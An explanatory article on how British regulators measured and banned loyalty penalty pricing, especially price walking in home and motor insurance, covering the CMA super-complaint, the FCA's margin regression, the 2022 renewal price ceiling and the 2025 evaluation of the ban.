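# How regulators detected and banned loyalty penalty pricing, and what their tests could show about AI pricing agents

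## What a loyalty penalty is and when a price difference is unfair

A loyalty penalty is the extra amount that a long-standing customer pays over a new customer for the same service, when neither cost nor risk explains the difference. It arises mostly in markets where contracts renew themselves, such as home and car insurance, energy, broadband, mobile phones, savings accounts and mortgages. Regulators in Britain and Ireland have measured the penalty in several of these markets and banned some forms of it. It is hard to measure because customers who pay more may also cost more to serve, and a price can be far too high even when everyone pays it. A pricing agent is an AI system that chooses prices or negotiates them with customers, with little or no human approval of each price. It might come to charge loyal customers more without anyone at the firm having decided that it should.

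The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition and consumer regulator, distinguished three ways a loyalty penalty can arise in *Tackling the loyalty penalty* (December 2018). In a price jump, an introductory deal ends and the customer moves automatically onto a higher rate, as often happens in broadband and mortgages. In price walking, the firm raises a customer's price at each renewal because the customer has stayed. Home insurance is the standard example. In legacy pricing, the firm launches cheaper or better tariffs but leaves existing customers on the old ones. For instance, some British broadband customers could have moved to a faster line at no extra cost but had not done so.

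A customer's tenure is how long they have been with a firm, usually counted in renewals. Long tenure does not prove that a customer pays a loyalty penalty, because some customers call every year to haggle and others are on old deals that are closed to new customers.

### Why the price alone misleads

Suppose two drivers each pay £400 for a year's car insurance. One is a new customer, and the insurer expects to spend £380 on the policy. The other has been with the firm for eight years, and the insurer expects to spend £300. Their prices are the same, so the useful figure is the margin, which is price minus expected cost, as a share of price. The insurer's margin is 5% (£20) on the new customer and 25% (£100) on the eight-year customer, who pays no less despite being cheaper to insure.

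A higher price can also be mistaken for a loyalty penalty. If the eight-year customer paid £500 and had expected costs of £475, the price would be £100 above the newcomer's, but the margin would be the same 5%. That customer would be paying more because of risk, so there would be no loyalty penalty.

Economists define price discrimination as charging customers different mark-ups over cost. In everyday use the term means charging different prices to customers who cost the same to serve. *Price discrimination in financial services* (Starks, Reynolds and colleagues, 2018), a research note for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, notes that the strict sense also covers charging equal prices to customers who cost different amounts to serve, as with the two drivers. It also explains why outsiders struggle to spot price discrimination in insurance. If premiums are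 higher in one postcode than another, that postcode may have more burglaries, or people there may put up with higher prices. Outsiders cannot tell which from the premiums alone, because they also need the insurer's own estimate of what each policy will cost.

According to Starks and colleagues, a firm can price discriminate only under three conditions: customers must differ in how sensitive they are to price, the firm must be able to tell them apart, and it must be able to keep the cheap offer from those it wants to charge more. Insurance and phone contracts belong to named people who cannot resell them, so in practice the condition that matters most is whether the firm can tell customers apart. Tenure is a crude but useful signal, because someone who has renewed five times without complaint will probably renew again.

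Better data let firms sort customers more finely. Personalised pricing means setting a price for one person using data about that person, and its critics call it surveillance pricing. Its extreme form is what economists call first-degree price discrimination, which *Differential pricing*, a note by Byrne and McCarthy for the Central Bank of Ireland, describes as charging each customer the most they will pay. In 2018 the CMA already expected that firms with more data would vary their yearly price increases from one customer to the next, based on signs that a particular person was unlikely to leave.

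### Cheap first, dear later

*Economic Research on Loyalty Price Discrimination* (Heidhues, Johnen and Rauber, 2020), a literature review that the CMA commissioned, uses an example of a two-period market to explain why a competitive firm would treat new customers so much better than existing ones. Every customer values the service at £100 a period, and it costs any firm £50 a period to provide. Switching to another firm in the second period costs the customer £40 in time and trouble.

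In the second period, rivals offer the service to new customers at cost, £50. A customer's current firm can charge £90 before switching becomes worthwhile, so it earns £40 on each customer it keeps. Firms anticipate this and compete for customers by cutting the first-period price to £10, where the £40 loss in the first period offsets the £40 profit in the second. The customer pays £10 and then £90, which adds up to the £100 cost of providing two periods of service.

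This is the waterbed effect, in which extra profit from one part of a market goes back to customers as lower prices in another. Here all of the extra profit goes back, and nobody is worse off, although the price has risen ninefold. In this model, the £80 gap between the two prices could equally be called an introductory discount or a loyalty penalty. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that the gap between old and new customers' prices is usually a poor measure of the harm to inert customers.

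The result changes if half the customers can switch for free in the second period, the other half still face the £40 of trouble, and firms cannot tell them apart at the outset. The free switchers will leave for a rival's £50 price, while the rest stay and pay £90. A new customer is now worth only £20 in later profit on average, so the first price settles at £30. Over both periods the switchers pay £80 and the stayers £120 for a service that costs £100. Firms still make no profit, because the extra £20 from each stayer funds a £20 discount for each switcher.

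Whether the price difference is objectionable depends a good deal on who switches and who stays. If the customers who can switch freely were poor students and those who stay were busy and rich, the same price difference would shift money from rich to poor.

The waterbed effect can also be incomplete, leaving firms with some of the later profit. If the service costs £20 a period, the first-period price would have to be minus £20, a cash bonus for joining, to cancel out that profit. People with no interest in the service would sign up for the money, so firms stop at about zero, and customers pay £60 over two periods for a service that costs £40. Firms that earn such surpluses have reason to spend them on winning more customers, through heavy advertising or high commissions to intermediaries. They may also pay for technology that identifies the people least likely to switch, which Heidhues and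 colleagues consider a pure waste for society.

### The arguments for and against

The best argument for letting firms charge newcomers less is that it makes them compete. With separate prices, a firm can go after a rival's customers without cutting the price for its own, and the rival may have to lower its prices to keep them. Introductory offers also lead people to try services they would not otherwise have bought, and the savings reward people for searching. Consumer advocates accept part of this argument. Which?, Britain's largest consumer association, said in its submission *CMA's investigation of the Citizens Advice loyalty penalty super complaint* that price discrimination "can be essential to markets functioning effectively", and asked for intervention where firms make it needlessly hard to shop around or exploit customers' blind spots. Economic theory also gives reason for caution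 about banning these price differences. If a firm must give its loyal customers every discount it gives newcomers, each discount costs it more, so it will offer fewer. Several of the models that Heidhues and colleagues survey have this result, though in some of them a ban still leaves people better off on balance.

But loyalty penalties also transfer money from inert to active customers, and people spend effort escaping them. A variant of the two-period model illustrates the second problem. If switching costs half the customers £35 and the other half £40, the most profitable price for existing customers is £85 and nobody switches. If those costs fall to £10 and £25, the most profitable price falls to £75, and half the customers leave, each spending £10 worth of effort to get the same service from another firm. Because firms compete away their profits in both cases, customers bear the whole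 loss, and easier switching leaves them about £5 worse off on average.

Much of the dispute is about whether loyalty penalty pricing raises average prices, which the CMA says depends on who switches. If most people shop around every few years, a new customer is likely to stay for a while, so firms will spend heavily to win one. But firms have little reason to compete for active customers when the same people switch every year and the rest never do, so they keep the profits they make from the inactive ones. Average prices are also more likely to rise when a firm uses its data mainly to sort its own loyal customers by how high a price they will accept.

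The reassuring version of the model also assumes that customers who sign up at £10 expect the later price of £90. Customers who do not know about the later price cannot weigh it against the discount, and many do not know. In polling reproduced in the annexes to the CMA's *Tackling the loyalty penalty*, 60% of people thought that home insurers charged loyal customers more than new ones, and only 41% thought that savings providers gave loyal customers a worse rate.

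Whether a price difference is unfair is a separate question. Starks and colleagues distinguish procedural fairness, which concerns how a firm treats people (such as whether it hides the renewal price or makes leaving difficult), from distributive fairness, which concerns whether some people should pay more than others. Regulators have long policed procedural fairness. Starks and colleagues call distributive fairness "subjective", and they thought that where average prices are no higher but the wrong people seem to be paying more, the FCA should consider whether the decision belonged to Parliament. The FCA's *6 evidential questions to help assess concerns about fairness in price discrimination* (2018) gives a rough guide: there is more cause for concern when the people paying more are old or poor than when they are rich and short of time, and when the difference in profit is large enough to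 hurt them.

### The super-complaint of 2018

Citizens Advice, a network of British charities that advises the public, complained to the CMA about loyalty penalties on 28 September 2018. It filed a "super-complaint", which the Enterprise Act 2002 allows certain consumer bodies to make about a market that appears to harm consumers significantly. The CMA must respond within 90 days. Citizens Advice had not used this power for seven years. Its complaint covered mobile phones, broadband, cash savings, home insurance and mortgages, but not energy, where a general price cap was about to take effect.

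Citizens Advice put the penalty at £4.1 billion a year. Its *Excessive prices for disengaged consumers* reports that eight in ten bill payers were paying it in at least one market. It also gives an average of £877 a year, which matches the sum of its separate averages for the five markets if home insurance is taken at the bottom of its range. The £877 therefore fits a household that pays a penalty in all five markets at once.

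The CMA responded on 19 December 2018 and put the total at about £4 billion. The two totals are close partly by luck. The CMA reused the charity's figures for savings and home insurance because it had nothing better. Its other three figures differed widely from the charity's, but the differences roughly cancelled out.

| Market | Citizens Advice, per year | CMA's preferred figure, per year | Customers, on the CMA's figure |
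|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile (with handset) | £473 million | £330 million | 1.5 million |
| Broadband | £1,280 million | £990 million | 8.7 million |
| Cash savings | £1,136 million | £1,136 million | not known |
| Home insurance | £709 million | £709 million | 12.4 million |
| Mortgages | £527 million | £800 million | 0.8 million |

Most of these figures are the number of long-standing customers multiplied by the average gap between their price and a newer customer's, and either number can be wrong. Citizens Advice estimated from a survey that 4 million people were still paying for a handset after their minimum term. Judging by phone companies' records, only about 3.7 million handset customers were past that term, and many of those had stopped paying for the phone. The broadband figure compares average spending in and out of contract without checking that the two groups bought the same package.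 Ofcom, the communications regulator, trusted only the part for customers without pay television, which would reduce the total to about £675 million. The savings figure uses interest rates from 2013. For home insurance, Citizens Advice combined people's recollections of how long they had held a policy with older price data from a few insurers.

The mortgage estimate is by far the best of the five. The FCA took borrowers whose introductory rate had ended, excluded those with little left to repay, and matched each of the rest to a popular two-year deal that the same lender would have given them. About half would have gained by switching to that deal, and the FCA included only those borrowers in its estimate.

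All five estimates compare prices or interest rates, not margins. They also do not show how much customers as a whole would save if the gap closed, because firms would then raise their prices for newcomers. The CMA acknowledged this and warned against reading the £4 billion as the amount by which prices were too high overall. It advised regulators to use the prices people actually pay in later work, to compare like with like (in insurance, customers of similar risk), and to record how long each person keeps paying the higher price. By the time of the CMA's *Loyalty penalty update* (2020), new studies by the FCA and Ofcom had reduced the total to £3.4 billion across more than 28 million customers, some of them counted in more than one market.

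### What the CMA could say about vulnerable customers

Citizens Advice argued that the penalty falls hardest on people who are old, poor, less educated or mentally ill. The CMA found good evidence that several of these groups stay longer with the same provider. Among people aged 65 and over with home insurance, 43% had been with the same insurer for ten years or more, compared with 16% of all policyholders. Among people with a lasting physical or mental health condition, 37% had stayed that long, compared with 12% of those without one. In home and motor insurance, 44% of people on low incomes said they shopped around little or not at all, compared with 15% of those on high incomes.

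Interviews with 49 people on low incomes showed some of the reasons people don't switch providers. One mother had to stay reachable in case her son's school needed her to give him emergency medicine, so she would not spend more than 15 minutes on the phone, which ruled out most calls to a cancellation line. Others feared that switching would cut off their supply or make them lose a benefit.

However, customers who stay longer do not necessarily pay more, and the CMA could not establish whether vulnerable customers were paying a penalty, or a larger one than others. The surveys recorded people's age, income and tenure but not their prices, while the firms knew the prices but often knew little about the people. There was also some evidence against a penalty, since unemployed renters and people with poor credit scores tended to shop around for home insurance. The CMA asked regulators to look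 into linking firms' price records to a large recurring survey, which would make it possible to check whether vulnerable customers pay more.

It recommended action without waiting for that check. It opened an enforcement case on anti-virus software, where subscriptions renewed automatically, and told regulators to consider limiting prices where the harm was clear. For insurance, it recommended that the FCA, which had just begun studying home and motor pricing, consider rules to restrict price walking. The FCA later banned the practice.

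## How the British regulator found price walking in home and motor insurance

When the CMA recommended restrictions on price walking in December 2018, the FCA already had evidence that home insurers did it. The FCA's *Pricing practices in the retail general insurance sector* (2018), published that October, covers 18 insurers and intermediaries. The insurers among them wrote over 40% of home policies in 2016. FCA staff, with help from Deloitte actuaries, held more than 100 meetings with the people who set prices, from heads of pricing to data scientists. They also asked each firm to split premiums for various customer groups into expected claims, the cost of serving the customer and margin.

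New customers often paid as much as 30% less than their policies cost to provide. Firms aimed to break even on them after two or three years by raising premiums sharply in the second and third years. People who had renewed for many years paid well above cost on average. The FCA executive Christopher Woolard wrote in *The FCA's Christopher Woolard on pricing* that home insurance customers who had stayed five years paid 70% more on average than new ones. Few firms tracked these differences closely. Three had no written pricing strategy and set prices to meet their business plans. Some had begun to cut prices for customers on whom they made unusually high margins, but could not always tell the FCA how many customers would benefit or by how much.

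The 2018 review had only averages for groups of customers, and its margins depended on assumptions about how to divide a firm's running costs between those groups. It also left out motor insurance. The FCA therefore opened a full market study of both products in the same month. The FCA's *General Insurance Pricing Practices* (2018), the study's terms of reference, reports that 31% of the home customers in the review had renewed at least five times, which gives an idea of how many people price walking could affect.

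### What the FCA demanded from firms

The market study cost almost £4 million, mostly in staff time, according to Insurance Age's *FCA spent nearly £4m on dual pricing market study*. Much of the work went into building a dataset that no outsider could have assembled. The FCA's interim report, *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), uses policy records from 24 insurers and intermediaries. The insurers in the sample collected at least three-quarters of all premiums in each market.

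Each firm had to randomly sample 3% of the customers it had on 1 July of each year from 2014 to 2018, without picking anyone twice. That gave the FCA about 15% of customers. For every year in which a sampled customer held the policy, the firm supplied the price, the expected claims cost, the sales channel, any discount, whether the policy would renew automatically, and details such as the customer's date of birth and past claims. The FCA received nearly 7 million yearly records for home insurance and 10 million for motor.

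The expected claims cost was the hardest item to get. The FCA wanted the insurer's own estimate from the day it sold the policy, but not all insurers had kept it, and some had to rerun their old risk models on old data. Intermediaries generally did not have the figure, so the FCA could calculate margins only for insurers. The industry also had no common system for numbering policies, so the FCA had to work out with each firm when a renewal counted as the same policy.

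Firms also gave the FCA their accounts, descriptions of their pricing models and strategies, contract terms and the letters they sent at renewal. The FCA then surveyed about 11,700 customers of these firms and matched their answers to the policy records. This linked what people paid to who they were, a link the CMA had lacked. The FCA could calculate a margin for 2,371 of the home customers and 5,108 of the motor customers.

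### The regression and its tenure coefficient

The FCA measured the loyalty penalty using the "customer margin", which is the premium minus expected claims. That margin has to cover commission, advertising and staff costs as well as profit.

Average margins rose with tenure in both markets. But long-standing customers also differ from new ones in age, in the type of policy they hold and in which insurer they use. The study's technical annex, the FCA's *General Insurance Pricing Practices Market Study* (2019), separates these influences with a regression in which each observation is one policy in one year. In symbols, the baseline model is:

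margin = α + β₁T₁ + β₂T₂ + … + β₁₁T₁₁ + γA + δP + θG + λV + firm + year + error

The equation treats the margin on a policy as a starting level, plus an amount that depends on tenure, plus adjustments for other features, plus an unexplained remainder. T₁ equals 1 if the customer has held the policy for one full year and 0 otherwise, T₂ does the same for two years, and so on up to T₁₁, which covers everyone past ten years. New customers have zeros for all of these and are the comparison group. A marks policies that renew automatically, P is the type of home policy (buildings, contents or both), G is the customer's age group, and V marks postcodes in deprived areas. The firm and year terms account for anything that raises or lowers all of one insurer's margins, or all margins in one year.

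Each β is therefore the average gap in margin between customers of a given tenure and new customers, after allowing for the other features in the model. These are the FCA's interim estimates, in percentage points of margin:

| Full years with the insurer | Home | Motor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 |
| 5 | 23 | 17 |
| 10 | 29 | 22 |
| More than 10 | 32 | 24 |

A 32-point gap in margin produces a larger percentage gap in price. Suppose a home insurer expects £100 of claims from each of two customers. At a 20% margin, the new customer pays £125. At a 52% margin, the customer of more than ten years pays £208, or two-thirds more for the same risk. With the motor coefficient of 24 points and the same starting margin, the long-standing customer would pay £179.

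The model accounts for risk through the margin, but percentage margins can still differ between low-risk and high-risk customers. An insurer that added a flat £50 to every policy would earn a 50% margin on a customer with £50 of expected claims and 20% on one with £200. If loyal customers tended to cost less to insure, their percentage margins would be higher even without a loyalty penalty. The FCA checked for this by sorting policies into four bands of expected claims cost and adding the bands to the model. The coefficient for customers of more than ten years rose to 34 points in home insurance and fell to 22 in motor, so differences in expected claims explain little of the gap.

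The role of sales channel is less certain. When the FCA added an indicator for whether the insurer had sold the policy directly or through a broker or comparison website, the motor coefficient stayed at 24 but the home coefficient fell to 27. Only 40% of the home records had this information, so part of that fall may come from the change of sample.

The average margin could also rise without any insurer raising anyone's margin, if customers on low margins left and those on high margins stayed. To test this, the FCA followed people who had joined in 2014 and compared the margins of those who renewed each year with the margins of those who left. It found no strong evidence that the leavers had lower margins, either in this group or among people who had joined in 2009. It also tracked individual policies and found that margins on the same policy rose markedly over the first five years, then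 more slowly. Customers on high margins were 3% more likely to renew, but most of the rise in the average came from insurers raising the margins of people who stayed.

Tenure explains only part of the variation in margins. All the variables in the baseline model together account for 22% of the variation in home insurance and 12% in motor. Customers with the same tenure often paid very different margins because insurers also considered many other factors.

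### How insurers priced a renewal

An insurer's price covered expected claims and running costs, plus a margin that most firms set separately for each customer. Only one firm in the sample applied the same margin to all its business. The others used what the FCA calls margin optimisation, in which statistical models estimate how a customer will respond to different prices.

Insurers set renewal prices mainly with retention models. A retention model uses customers' responses to past renewal offers to estimate each current customer's chance of renewing at a range of prices. Suppose two customers, Ann and Bob, each cost £200 to insure and serve. The model estimates Ann's chance of renewing at 90% if the price is £240 and 85% if it is £280. Bob's chances are 80% and 30%. Raising the price from £240 to £280 increases the insurer's expected profit on Ann from £36 to £68 but reduces its expected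 profit on Bob from £32 to £24. A firm that maximises this year's profit will therefore charge Ann £280 and Bob £240, although they cost the same.

Many firms used lifetime value models, which estimate the profit, after costs, that an insurer expects from a customer over several renewals, including sales of extras such as legal cover. With such a model, an insurer can justify selling the first policy at a loss to someone who will probably stay. To keep the models accurate, firms continually tested small price changes to see how many customers accepted them.

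The models used from under 50 to over 400 pieces of information about a customer. Some of this information, such as whether a home has a smoke detector, also predicts claims. Other details, including where the customer shops, which web browser they use and what time of day they buy, have no obvious link to risk. A few insurers treated automatic renewal as a sign that a customer would accept a higher price, and at least one charged these customers higher margins as a result.

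Price walking was sometimes simpler than this. Firms often knew little about customers on policies they had stopped selling, and some raised all of those customers' prices by the same amount every year. However, most firms capped the margin or commission they could take from one customer.

### Why customers could not see it

A customer whose premium rises from £200 to £230 cannot tell why. Claims may have become more expensive, the tax on insurance may have gone up, or the insurer may have decided this customer was unlikely to leave. From April 2017, FCA rules required insurers to print last year's premium beside the new one, which shows the increase but not the reason. The customer sees neither the insurer's estimate of their claims nor the price a new customer with the same risk would pay.

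Renewal letters did little to help customers. Some of the letters the FCA read attributed price rises to higher costs or taxes, but none mentioned the end of an introductory discount or any other pricing practice. None told customers they could negotiate, though a number of firms were willing to. Of the surveyed customers who had tried negotiating, 60% said they got a lower price for the same cover. Some letters prominently told customers that they did not need to do anything if their details had not changed.

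About 90% of people surveyed thought that new customers paid less than comparable existing ones. Yet about a third assumed that price rises reflected higher insurance costs, and even those who did not assume this could find out how their own price compared only by collecting other quotes.

### Six million policyholders and £1.2 billion

To count the people paying a lot more than average, the FCA set thresholds based on the average margin for each product. In motor insurance, this margin was 24%, equivalent to a £100 premium on £76 of expected claims. The FCA called a margin "high" if the premium was at least 50% above the market average for the same risk, here a premium of at least £150 and a margin of at least 49%. A margin was "very high" if the premium was at least double the average, here a margin of at least 62%.

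By this measure, insurers earned high or very high margins on about 4.2 million home policies and 1.9 million motor policies in 2018. These policies made up 37% of contents-only policies, 24% of buildings-only policies, 20% of combined home policies and 8% of motor policies. The chance of paying such a margin rose steeply the longer a customer stayed with an insurer. For combined home cover, it was 5% for new customers and 60% for those who had stayed more than ten years. For motor cover, it was 2% and 32%.

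If all these customers had paid the average margin for their product, they would have saved about £750 million on home insurance and £500 million on motor. The FCA rounded the total to £1.2 billion a year, or roughly £200 for each of the six million.

This sum includes more than the loyalty penalty, though it is often taken for the size of it. Among customers paying high or very high margins, about a quarter of those with home insurance and nearly half of those with motor insurance had been with their insurer for less than four years, and some had only just joined. When the FCA announced its final report in September 2020, it attributed only "some" of the £1.2 billion to harmful pricing practices. Customers as a whole could not have saved the full amount either, as was also true of the CMA's £4 billion. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* page gives a corrected estimate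 that its remedies would save consumers £4.2 billion over ten years, about a third of £1.2 billion a year.

### Mixed evidence on vulnerable customers

The FCA looked for a vulnerability penalty in two ways, and neither gave a clear answer. In the large dataset, it could identify vulnerable people only by postcode. Home customers in "hard-pressed" areas paid margins 3 points higher than others with the same tenure and other features, but the gap shrank to 1 point and was no longer statistically significant once the model included the bands of expected claims cost. In motor insurance, the gap was 1 point without the bands and 2 points with them.

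The survey gave better information but covered far fewer people. Home customers with at least one sign of vulnerability (poor health, a recent upheaval such as bereavement, little financial resilience, or low confidence with money) paid an average margin of 35%, against 31% for all home customers. Those with little financial resilience paid 44%. These averages are not adjusted for tenure or any other factor. The FCA also checked whether vulnerability was more common among people paying high margins, and found that none of the four kinds consistently was. One of its definitions of a high margin left only 103 home customers to study.

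Among people with combined home cover, those with incomes under £30,000 paid higher margins than those who earned more, which is consistent with the averages for vulnerable people. Older people were also more likely to pay high margins, mostly because they had stayed longer with their insurer. However, the 2018 review had found low average margins among unemployed renters and people with poor credit scores. The evidence supports modest concern about vulnerable home insurance customers and hardly any about vulnerable drivers.

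Customers' understanding of the market was a better predictor of the margins they paid. The FCA classed more than half of the surveyed customers as possibly unaware of how competitive their deal was. These customers paid margins 6 points higher than the rest in home insurance, but only 1 point higher in motor insurance.

### The insurers' case and the FCA's answers

Insurers' main explanation for raising prices at renewal was that they had to recover their losses on new customers. The two-period model of Heidhues and colleagues follows the same logic. The FCA agreed that a high margin in one year could make up for an earlier discount, and it set its thresholds high enough for a firm to recover a typical discount over time. It also found no evidence that profits were excessive. Home insurers made about £8 a year per policy on the insurance itself and motor insurers £2, before income from extras,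 instalment plans and investments.

But many insurers kept raising margins after recovering the discount. The customers who received discounts were also often not the ones who paid for them, since someone who switches insurer every year never repays any. This would be fairer if insurers gave their deepest discounts to the people they would later charge most. Firms told the FCA that they competed harder for customers they expected to be more profitable over time. But in its initial analysis, the FCA found little sign that less aware customers paid lower margins when they joined.

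Much of the money went on winning customers. Insurers, intermediaries and comparison websites together spent £2.3 billion a year on commission, advertising and marketing, and for home insurers these costs came to 29% of premiums. When the FCA asked people to value the effort of searching and switching, they put it at an average of £38 for home insurance and £42 for motor.

The FCA's case that competition was failing rested largely on customers' awareness of whether they had a good deal. A rival could win over customers who disliked switching by offering a big enough discount, but it had little chance with those who wrongly believed they already had a good deal, because they never looked for another. The FCA found no link between an insurer's margin on a customer and that customer's estimated cost of switching, although it conceded that this cost is hard to measure. It did find a link between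 margin and awareness, but the evidence was convincing for home insurance and weak for motor.

The FCA's measure deducted only claims, so differences in the other costs of serving customers could also explain a gap in margins. The 2018 review had tried to deduct these costs and still found that margins rose with tenure, though it warned that its method of allocating them might be inaccurate. Including some of the missing costs would widen the gap, because insurers pay comparison websites a fee when they win a new customer. The websites earned about £45 on each home policy and £51 on each motor policy. A rising margin does not prove discrimination at any particular firm. In *An evaluation of our GIPP remedies* (2025), a later study of the ban, the FCA accepted that some insurers could explain why their margins rose with tenure.

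The industry's trade bodies had published principles on excessive differences between new and renewal prices in May 2018, and some firms were reducing their highest margins over several renewals, so the industry could also argue that it was already changing. The FCA compared customers who had joined in different years and found that margins were still rising for the most recent ones. But its data ended in 2018, which was too early to test the effect of the principles.

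The final report of September 2020 confirmed the main interim findings and proposed that renewing customers should pay no more than new ones buying through the same channel. According to the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* (2021), which contains the final rules, most respondents to the proposals accepted that the regulator needed to act on price walking and mainly asked how the ban would work.

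## The British insurance ban and what it changed

Since 1 January 2022, British home and motor insurers have not been allowed to charge a renewing customer more than they would charge the same person as a new customer. The FCA calls this ceiling the equivalent new business price. The rule does not set prices or margins, and insurers may still charge riskier customers more. They may also charge a renewing customer less than the ceiling for any reason, including long tenure.

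### How a firm works out the ceiling

The FCA sets out the detailed rules in *ICOBS 6B Home insurance and motor insurance pricing*, a chapter of its rulebook. Suppose Carol bought car insurance through a comparison website three years ago. When her insurer prepares her renewal notice, it must work out what she would pay as a new customer that day.

The insurer must assume that Carol comes through the same sales channel as when she first bought. Each comparison website and each chain of intermediaries counts as a separate channel. If the insurer no longer sells through Carol's website, it uses the channel that most of its new customers use. Firms should not selectively close channels to exploit price differences between them.

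The insurer must then update its estimate of Carol's risk with anything it has learned during the year, whether that raises or lowers her price. This includes information it would not have about a new customer, such as data from a device that records how she drives.

Next, the insurer subtracts any cash incentive that Carol would qualify for as a new customer. If new customers pay £400 and get £40 cashback, it can charge her at most £360 to renew. Shopping vouchers, free months and loyalty-scheme points also count, even if another company provides them with the insurer's money. Toys, carbon offsetting and a chance to win back the premium do not count, because they have no definite cash value. The insurer must also allow for discounts that new customers negotiate individually.

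Firms have some discretion. An insurer may price new customers partly on how long before the start date they asked for a quote. Carol is renewing, so she has no such figure, and the insurer can decide what to assume as long as its choice does not make prices rise with tenure. The channel rule also allows some price differences. Someone who first bought by phone gets the current phone price for new customers, which may be higher than the website price.

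If a firm no longer sells a customer's policy, it has no new customers to compare them with. It must find the most similar product that it or its group still sells, and adjust that product's price for real differences in cost. If nothing is similar enough, no exact ceiling applies, but the customer's price should not be materially higher than they would pay for the same cover elsewhere.

The same limit applies to extras such as legal cover and to the interest on monthly instalments, so a firm cannot move the loyalty penalty there. The limit restricts only the difference between what renewing and new customers pay. According to the law firm HFW's briefing *FCA focus on retail insurance*, around 60% of people who pay in instalments face headline interest rates of 20% to 30%. A firm can still charge renewing customers these rates if new customers pay them too.

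A firm could keep to the ceiling and still charge loyal customers more if its model produced higher "new customer" prices for people with long tenure, so the FCA also bans firms from systematically discriminating by tenure when they calculate the ceiling. Under its guidance, the gap between the insurer's price for the risk and the price the customer pays should not grow with tenure. The market study's regression measured something similar, but firms now have to check this themselves and keep records of how they did so.

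The FCA says firms should not communicate with long-standing customers in ways likely to discourage them from shopping around or haggling. Firms may still cut the price for a customer who haggles, so two people with the same risk and the same policy can legally renew at different prices. To block some ways around the ceiling, the FCA also says a firm should not move existing customers to a new company, or sell them a policy that is only superficially different, if the main effect is to raise their price.

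### Auto-renewal, attestations and pricing returns

At the same time, the FCA made automatic renewal easier to stop, because some insurers had required customers to phone to cancel it. Firms must now tell customers, at the first sale and at each renewal, whether the policy will renew automatically. They must also let customers cancel automatic renewal through at least the channels they could use to buy the policy. This rule covers all general insurance except private health and pet insurance.

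To help the FCA check compliance with the pricing rules, a senior manager at each firm had to sign an attestation by 31 March each year. It confirmed that the firm had followed the rules throughout the previous calendar year and was not discriminating by tenure. Firms also had to keep evidence, such as minutes of pricing committees and analyses of whether similar customers paid different prices. In 2022 the FCA asked 48 brokers and 18 insurers how they checked that they were not discriminating. Only 11 of the 66 had records that met the FCA's expectations, according to Insurance Age's *Under 20% of firms meet FCA expectations on attestation records*.

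In June 2025 the FCA proposed dropping the attestation. It said there were "more proportionate ways" to keep senior managers accountable, according to Insurance Age's *FCA looks at removing further unnecessary data reporting*. The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 132* (2025) records that all seven respondents on this point agreed. The FCA's *Data Decommissioning (No 2) Instrument 2025* (2025) abolished the requirement from 1 August 2025. The ceiling and the duty to keep records stayed in force.

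Firms still send the FCA pricing returns showing how prices vary with customer tenure. However, the FCA's *Data Decommissioning Instrument 2026* (2026) removed three of the forms from 1 April 2026, including two that reported discontinued policies separately. The ceiling is hardest to calculate for those policies, and some insurers had price-walked them before the ban. The FCA therefore now has less detail on policies where price walking could plausibly survive. Its latest consultation on insurance rules, *Simplifying the insurance rules* (2026), does not propose lifting the ceiling.

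### Did price walking stop?

In July 2025, the FCA's economists published their evaluation of the ban (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025). *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* draws on data from 16 home insurance firms, which held about 80% of their market, and 13 motor insurance firms, which held about 57% of theirs. Each firm supplied the policies of roughly 10% of its customers from the start of 2019 to March 2024, giving about 7.8 million yearly records for home insurance and 11.7 million for motor.

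| Average yearly price | 2019 to 2021 | 2022 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Home, gap | existing pay £95.38 more | existing pay £49.17 more |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 |
| Motor, gap | new pay £20.76 more | new pay £109.19 more |

Existing home insurance customers paid 54% more than new ones before the ban and 22% more after it. The gap narrowed almost entirely because new customers paid about £46 more. The average price for existing customers barely changed, which was a fall in real terms because inflation was high.

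In motor insurance, the price gap between new and existing customers widened, and the FCA counts this as a success. Long-standing motor customers are cheaper to insure on average, partly because they tend to have more driving experience. Before the ban they paid almost as much as new customers, so insurers earned much higher margins on them. If prices followed risk, long-standing customers would pay clearly less. The general rise in motor prices does not explain the wider gap. If both groups' prices had risen by 12%, as the average motor price did, the gap would have grown only to about £23.

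Chan and colleagues also compared margins, because prices alone cannot show how big the motor gap should be. In both home and motor insurance, average margins still rose with tenure after the ban, but much less than before.

The comparison of margins has weaknesses. Several firms told the FCA that they had changed how they estimated claims during the period, which may explain some of the 49% rise in the average expected claims cost of a home policy, from £92.26 to £137.51. If a new method raised the estimates most for long-standing customers, margins would look flatter even if prices had not changed. As in the market study, the margins also leave out the cost of serving customers. The years before the ban were also unusual, because lockdowns reduced traffic and motor claims. But the price gap in home insurance, which does not depend on claims estimates, narrowed as expected from the ban.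 Overall, there is good evidence that price walking fell substantially.

### What supervisors found

Some groups of policies still had margins that rose with tenure after Chan and colleagues allowed for customers' age and location. FCA supervisors investigated firms whose pricing returns showed possible breaches, firms that could not sign the attestation, and firms whose customers reported price rises at renewal.

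The breaches supervisors found were mostly technical errors. For example, a system might fail to update a price when a customer's details change. Any error that pushes a renewal price above the ceiling breaks the rule, even if it is unintentional. Firms compensated the customers affected. A few firms had misunderstood the rules, but supervisors found no evidence of deliberate avoidance. Chan and colleagues call technical errors common but not unreasonably frequent. They do not give the number of breaches or the amount of compensation, so outsiders cannot check that judgement.

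In many other cases, firms had an acceptable explanation for margins that rose with tenure. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of two kinds of new customer. It earns a 10% margin on people who compare prices carefully and 30% on people who choose it for its brand, and keeps each person's margin the same at every renewal. If half of the careful shoppers leave each year, but only a tenth of the others do, the average margin will be 20% among new customers and 29% among those who have renewed five times. The average rises because the careful shoppers leave sooner. Each renewing customer still pays the same as a similar new customer, so the insurer has not broken the rule.

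Customers who stay still pay more relative to their risk than customers who leave, but they have done so from the start. The market study looked for this kind of sorting before the ban and found no strong evidence of it, so sorting does not explain the old pattern, though it could explain much of what remains. A firm could also choose its customer segments because they predict who will stay. Average margins by tenure would look the same in both cases, so the FCA would have to examine the firm's reasons for choosing its segments to tell the two cases apart.

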